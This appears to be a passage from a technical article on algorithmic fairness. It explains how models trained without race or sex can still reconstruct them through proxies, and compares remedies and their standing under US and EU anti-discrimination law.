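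Now penalize only the weight on A, with half the average squared error as the loss. For λ up to 1, the fitted model is

(2 − 2λ)A + (1 + λ)X.

At λ = 1 the weight on A reaches zero, although its true coefficient is 2, and it stays at zero for any larger λ. By then the coefficient on X has risen from 1 to 2, so the model is 2X and its average predictions for the two groups differ by 4. The original gap was 6, and A's own effect accounted for 4 of it, but removing A narrowed the gap by only 2.

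Least squares recovered the other 2 points through X. The best linear guess of A from X is X/2, because their covariance is 1 and the variance of X is 2. Least squares in effect replaces the missing 2A with 2 × X/2, which adds 1 to X's coefficient. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

The gap shrinks as the proxy gets noisier. If U has variance v, the model without A gives X a coefficient of (3 + v)/(1 + v), and the gap is twice that. With v = 0.1, X predicts A almost perfectly and the gap is about 5.6. With v = 10, it is about 2.4, close to the gap of 2 that X would produce with its true coefficient.

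A network can predict A from X slightly better than a linear model can. If U is normally distributed with variance 1, the best prediction of A from X is tanh(X), so a flexible network trained without A approaches X + 2 tanh(X). Its average prediction differs by about 4.2 between the two values of A.

In the earlier insurance example, the coefficients on race and the proxy had opposite signs, and removing race created a gap. Here they have the same sign, so removing race narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

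### Inputs that reveal A only together

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let A = X₁ × X₂. Neither input alone helps anyone guess A, since A is equally likely to be −1 or 1 whatever the value of X₁, and the same goes for X₂. Both correlations with A are zero. Yet

ReLU(X₁ + X₂) + ReLU(−X₁ − X₂) − 1 = A.

If the two inputs are equal, their sum is 2 or −2, so one unit outputs 2, the other outputs 0, and the result is 1. If they differ, the sum is 0, both units output 0, and the result is −1. Two hidden units can therefore reproduce A exactly, with no weight on A.

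Suppose the outcome is Y = 2A + noise. A linear model fitted on X₁ and X₂ predicts the same value for everyone, so removing A eliminates the gap between the two groups' average predictions. A network fitted on the same two inputs can predict 2A for everyone, which leaves a gap of 4, the same as if A were an input. The certificate is still valid because the network doesn't take A as an input.

The group Lasso can easily produce this result. Once the network computes A from the other two inputs, its remaining errors are only noise, so the gradient for A's weights is close to zero and even a weak penalty removes them. As with the interchangeable inputs discussed earlier, the data can't determine which version of A the network should use. The zero means that A is redundant, even though A matters more to the outcome than anything else does. Fairness researchers call this redundant encoding.

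*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) defines a proxy as a part of a model that influences the output and is associated with the protected attribute. By that definition, the proxy in this network is the pair of hidden units, so a lender who checks the inputs one at a time will not find it.

Many lenders check the remaining inputs one at a time, often by correlation. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, shows that correlation can miss even a single-input proxy. In one simulation, a group made up 20% of the population but about 91% of the people in one narrow range of an input's values, yet the input's correlation with group membership was only 0.02. Sharma therefore looks for the range of values in which the group's share is highest. This search would detect the simulated input but not X₁ or X₂, because A splits evenly at every value of each.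 To detect those, a lender has to train a flexible classifier to predict A from all the remaining inputs together.

### Models trained without the protected attribute

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained such classifiers on seven datasets. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

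They also tested what a model can learn about a group without receiving the protected attribute. In the training data but not the test data, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's favorable outcomes, such as a high income, to unfavorable ones. They changed outcomes in only this group, which a model without the attribute could single out only through the other inputs.

The table shows most of their results, averaged over ten runs. The gap is the difference between the groups in true-positive rate, the share of people with a favorable outcome for whom the model predicts one.

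| Data | Protected attribute | AUC for predicting it | Gap, original outcomes | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.998 | 1 point | 9 | 48 |
| Crime rates | Race | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Census income | Sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin conditions | Skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
| German credit | Age | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
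| Census employment | Race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The X-ray network received only images, but these reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly. Changing a fifth of the women's positive diagnoses raised the gap from 1 point to 9. On the census income data, the same change raised it from 8 to 21. Where the other inputs revealed little about the attribute, as in the last two rows, no change in the gap was statistically significant. The German credit results varied widely between runs, so a difference of a few points there means little.

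Some other difference between the datasets could explain this pattern, so Ceccon and colleagues also removed the strongest predictors of the attribute one at a time from the census income and employment data. As the AUC fell, the altered outcomes had less effect on the gap, which supports the view that the bias entered through the proxies.

The researchers in that experiment added the bias themselves, but two studies of bail decisions in New York City look for bias in real records. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* examines a machine-learning model trained without race or ethnicity. The model's release rate would be 8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested again. This difference accounts for 77% of the racial gap in the model's recommendations.

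*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) finds the same problem in a linear risk score of the kind courts commonly use. The score rates Black defendants 2.5 percentage points riskier than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The difference comes from inputs such as prior felony convictions, which Black defendants are more likely to have than white defendants who pose the same risk. This could reflect bias in past policing and prosecution.

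The comparison is difficult because nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released. The city assigns judges to cases almost at random, and some judges release far more people than others. Arnold and colleagues therefore use the misconduct rates of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate the rate if everyone were released. No judge releases everyone, so the results depend on this extrapolation.

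In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness Setting* (2023), Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues propose a bias test that needs only a model's decisions. For each rejected applicant, they look for small changes to inputs other than sex that would lead to approval. A separate classifier then predicts the sex of the original and the altered applicant. If many rejected women are approved only after changes that cause them to be classified as male, the model may be biased. They find that models trained without sensitive attributes are often biased.

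This test is better as a warning than as proof. A model might use income only because income helps people repay. If men in the data earn more, raising a woman's income until the model approves her also makes her application look more like a man's, even though the model isn't using income to guess her sex.

### Comparing the remedies

A lender who wants to limit the effect of proxies can remove the proxies too, fix A at one value after training, or penalize differences between the groups' scores. The table compares these choices in the linear example. The first error column gives the average squared error beyond the noise. The second gives the same error if the 2A in the recorded outcomes is itself a bias and the true outcome is X + noise. This could happen if, for instance, the records understate how often one group repaid.

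| Model | Prediction | Gap | Error if the records are right | Error if 2A is a bias in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on both inputs | 2A + X | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A zeroed | 2X | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A fixed at its mean | X | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Equal outcomes, using A | X − A | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Both inputs removed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

If the records are right, every reduction in the gap makes the predictions worse. If they are biased, the model with A fixed at its mean is the most accurate, and zeroing A halves the error of the model fitted on both inputs. We can't tell from the recorded data alone which column applies.

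#### Removing the proxies as well

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) uses "suppression" to mean removing A and the inputs that correlate strongly with it. A lender could do this with the group Lasso by raising the multipliers on those inputs. The resulting zeros certify that the network is functionally independent of both A and its proxies. They guarantee statistical independence from A only if the remaining inputs together contain no information about A.

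That condition is hard to meet. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, argue that excluding every correlate of race is unlikely to work in practice because nearly all the inputs to such models correlate with race. Even removing every correlated input may not be enough, as the X₁ and X₂ example shows.

Removing a single proxy can reduce a model's performance only slightly. Sharma trained a model on Californian census data to predict which people earn more than $50,000. Education was a proxy for the census category "some other race", which made up 11.7% of the records but about 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Dropping education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. A lender that removed dozens of such inputs would see a larger drop.

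Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, proposes keeping an adjusted version of the proxy instead. The method uses the other inputs to calculate a correction, then adds it to each person's value so that one group is less concentrated in any range of values. When a neural network calculated moderate to strong corrections, the adjusted input kept between 51% and 89% of education's contribution to the AUC. The group's highest share of any range fell from 29% to between 14% and 24%.

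However, the final model receives both the adjusted input and the inputs that determine the correction, so a flexible network could learn to undo the correction and recover the original value. The adjustment therefore limits what can be inferred from that input alone, but doesn't guarantee a limit on what the network can infer from all its inputs together.

Removing proxies for one protected attribute can also make a model reveal more about another. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), a law article, gives the example of a model chosen to reveal as little as possible about sex, which may reveal more about race. It suggests choosing the model that reveals the least on average across the protected attributes. That model could still reveal one of them very well.

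#### Fixing A after training

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, instead include A during fitting. In the linear example, the fitted coefficient on X is then 1, the correct value, because X doesn't have to stand in for A. Afterward, the lender enters the average value of A, which is 0, for everyone. The prediction becomes X, and the gap falls to 2.

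Pope and Sydnor illustrate the method with data from a US program that profiles unemployed workers. They present it as more accurate than banning the contentious variables outright. The table shows the same result if the records are right, with an error of 4 for fixing A and 10 for removing both inputs. Fixing A does not use X to guess A, so it is less accurate than zeroing A alone, which has an error of 2.

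Yang and Dobbie propose two related methods for bail decisions. According to the Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of “Race Blind” Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom*, the methods use race to estimate the model but leave out individuals' race when making decisions. On New York City data, both would detain substantially fewer Black defendants than commonly used algorithms do. Prince and Schwarcz, in the *Iowa Law Review*, likewise list models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables as a possible legal remedy for proxy discrimination.

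This remedy supports the claim of functional independence, since everyone gets the same value of A. Unlike a zeroed group, it also supports the claim that X's weight reflects X's own relationship with the outcome. A gap of 2 in outcomes remains because of a real difference in X, and whether that is acceptable depends on what X measures.

Applying it to a network requires some care because, if sex is coded as 0 or 1, an average of 0.5 is an input that never occurred in training. A safer version calculates each applicant's score once for each value of A, then averages the scores using the same averaging weights for everyone. This average is functionally independent of A even if the network is not, so an auditor has to check the averaging code as well as the network's weights.

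The lender should also avoid penalizing A during the fit. In the linear example, the group Lasso at λ = 0.5 gives the model A + 1.5X. Holding A fixed then leaves a gap of 3 instead of 2, because the penalty has already moved some of A's effect onto X.

The method can also fail when other inputs determine A exactly. In the X₁ and X₂ example, the network may compute A from those inputs and put no weight on A itself. Fixing A then leaves every prediction unchanged.

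#### Penalizing differences between groups

A lender can instead add a term to the training loss that grows with the difference between the groups' average scores, which pushes the network toward equal outcomes. This supports a claim of approximate statistical independence in the population the lender measured, but it doesn't certify functional independence.

It may even make the network more sensitive to A. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained large image-recognition networks to label photographs of celebrities, for example as smiling or not. The networks received only the photographs, and a penalty of this kind discouraged differences between groups such as men and women. The researchers then used a linear classifier to try to predict the protected attribute from each network's last hidden layer.

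They did this for 72 pairs of a label and a protected attribute, with up to 12 penalty strengths for each pair. In 71 of the 72, the attribute tended to become easier to recover as the penalty grew, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. When the label was "attractive" and the attribute was sex, the classifier's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

When the inputs predict different outcomes for two groups, a network that equalizes those outcomes has to raise one group's scores and lower the other's, so it needs information about who belongs to which group. Lohaus and colleagues built a second kind of network that does this explicitly, by predicting sex separately and adding a multiple of that prediction to the score. On some tasks, its decisions closely matched those of the penalized networks. The researchers could also identify people who would have received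 a favorable decision if they had appeared to be of the other sex.

This does not result only from training. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier proof about the most accurate predictor that gives both groups the same distribution of scores without receiving A. For each person, this predictor depends on the probability of belonging to each group given the other inputs.

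In the linear example, suppose U is normally distributed, higher outcomes are better, and a lender wants to approve exactly half of each group using only X. The rule that selects the people with the highest expected outcomes under these limits approves everyone whose X is above about 1.39 or between −1.39 and 0. It therefore approves someone with X = −1 and rejects someone with X = 1, even though the second person's expected outcome is higher. A positive X suggests that A = 1, so the rule in effect sets a cutoff of 1.39 for people who probably belong to that group and −1.39 for people who probably don't.

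Some methods try to remove information about A from the hidden layers instead of equalizing only the output. Lohaus and colleagues expect these methods to avoid the problem, at least in the final hidden layer, but note that they typically lose more accuracy.

All these methods need a record of A for the training data, and measuring the gap needs one too. Lenders who don't collect race often estimate it from names and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that treating these estimates as true race makes disparities look smaller, even when most of the estimates are correct. In the linear example, the model 2X has a true gap of 4. If a random 10% of people in each group are assigned to the wrong group, the measured gap is 3.2.

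### Which fairness standards does a zeroed group meet?

A zeroed group meets the standard of unawareness if A has no other route to the decision. It guarantees equal outcomes only if the remaining inputs, taken together, are independent of A.

Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness, a stricter standard than unawareness. It requires a person's prediction to stay the same in a hypothetical world where that person's protected attribute had been different. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a loan decision that doesn't change with race when all other attributes remain constant. Their example describes functional independence, which a zeroed group guarantees. But under Kusner and colleagues' definition, anything the protected attribute causes must change along with it.

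In the linear example, suppose A causes part of X, as the equation X = A + U suggests. Changing A from −1 to 1 then raises X by 2. The prediction of the model with A zeroed, 2X, rises by 4, so that model is not counterfactually fair. Neither is the model with A fixed at its mean, whose prediction rises by 2. The model X − A is counterfactually fair because it equals U, which doesn't change, but it has a weight of −1 on A. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) uses the same kind of cancellation for a proxy, with the proxy's direct influence on the prediction set to offset its influence through other inputs.

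A zeroed group therefore guarantees counterfactual fairness only if A causes none of the inputs the network uses. This might be plausible for a few inputs, but income, occupation and address can all depend on how others have treated someone because of race or sex. Counterfactual fairness also requires a causal model, and people can reasonably disagree about which one is right.

#### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

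A zeroed group is useful evidence against disparate treatment because it shows that the network does not take race as an input, but it may not be conclusive. Lohaus and colleagues cite an argument that a model still treats people differently because of a protected attribute if it reconstructs that attribute from other inputs and relies on it. On this view, the network that computes A from X₁ and X₂ would be a case of disparate treatment despite its certificate. Sharma makes a similar point about lending models that use postal codes or surnames.

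American lenders still may not use proxies on purpose. A lender who raised the penalty on race, knowing that two other inputs would replace it, could hardly use the zero weights on race as a defense.

Some remedies for unequal outcomes carry legal risks. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has prohibited different cutoff scores for different races or sexes on employment-related tests, even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. Lohaus and colleagues argue that networks trained for equal outcomes can have the same effect as using different cutoffs and are likely to be unlawful in many situations, though this is their interpretation of the law and not a court's.

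Arnold and colleagues describe the same conflict for bail. A conventional risk score that leaves out race may lead to disparate-impact liability if it rates equally risky defendants differently by race. Their method removes this difference by subtracting a race-related amount from each input. This use of race may count as disparate treatment, and a zero on race would rule it out. The method also reduces the average squared error by 12.1%, because it corrects for the missing outcomes of detained defendants.

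A zeroed group is no defense against a disparate-impact claim, which concerns the outcomes of a neutral rule. The gap of 4 in the model 2X would raise the same questions whether or not A was ever an input. Federal agencies now pursue such claims much less. An executive order of April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directed them to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and in 2026 the CFPB removed the theory from its lending rules. But the 1991 amendments wrote disparate impact into Title VII itself, so an agency can't remove it by changing a regulation. Workers can still sue, so a zero on race gives an American lender more legal protection than it gives an American employer.

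#### Direct and indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law makes a similar distinction. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral criterion that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A zeroed group helps answer a claim of direct discrimination but does little to answer one of indirect discrimination. Lohaus and colleagues note that EU law gives organizations more freedom than American law to correct indirect discrimination.

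The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for scoring individuals' credit, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Ceccon and colleagues observe that the law doesn't specify how to do this. Zeroing the race input would not satisfy the duty, because the harm in their experiments came from biased outcomes and strong proxies in the training data.

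Such an examination usually requires data on A, but the EU's data-protection law restricts the collection of information on racial or ethnic origin, as Wang and colleagues point out. The AI Act makes an exception for providers when processing such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A European lender can therefore have a lawful reason to hold data on ethnicity for testing while keeping it out of the network.

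### The case for unawareness

Removing a protected attribute can still be useful. In the linear example, it reduces the gap from 6 to 4. If the 2A in the records is a bias, it also halves the error. Unlike the model fitted on both inputs, the model 2X gives the same prediction to any two people with the same X.

The experiment by Ceccon and colleagues offers some evidence for this. In the most extreme version of their test on census employment data, the training records falsely showed every member of the disadvantaged racial group as unemployed. A model with race as an input could have learned to predict unemployment for all of them. When the model had only weak proxies for race, the gap between the two groups' true-positive rates rose only from 5 points to 9. The advantaged group's true-positive rate also fell, so the bias had spread over both groups instead of falling on one.

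Removing A also limits what a malicious modeler can do. With A as an input, a lender could subtract 4 points from everyone in one group and from nobody else. With only X, lowering that group's scores also affects members of the other group with similar values of X. This protection is strong when the other inputs predict A poorly and disappears when they predict it exactly. A lender who shows a regulator that the network's weights on race are zero should therefore also report how well the remaining inputs predict race.

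The alternatives are more demanding. Equal outcomes may require treating people with identical applications differently, and counterfactual fairness requires agreement on what race or sex causes. It is coherent to believe that a lender should never consider an applicant's sex, whatever the effect on averages, and EU law on insurance premiums partly reflects this view.

A lender can keep race out of the network but store it separately for testing, to measure the gap, look for proxies and check whether the outcomes in its records are biased. If the law prevents lenders from collecting race, as it often does for American creditors outside mortgage lending, they can still prove that the network ignores race, but they have to estimate applicants' race to find out how the network's decisions affect each group.
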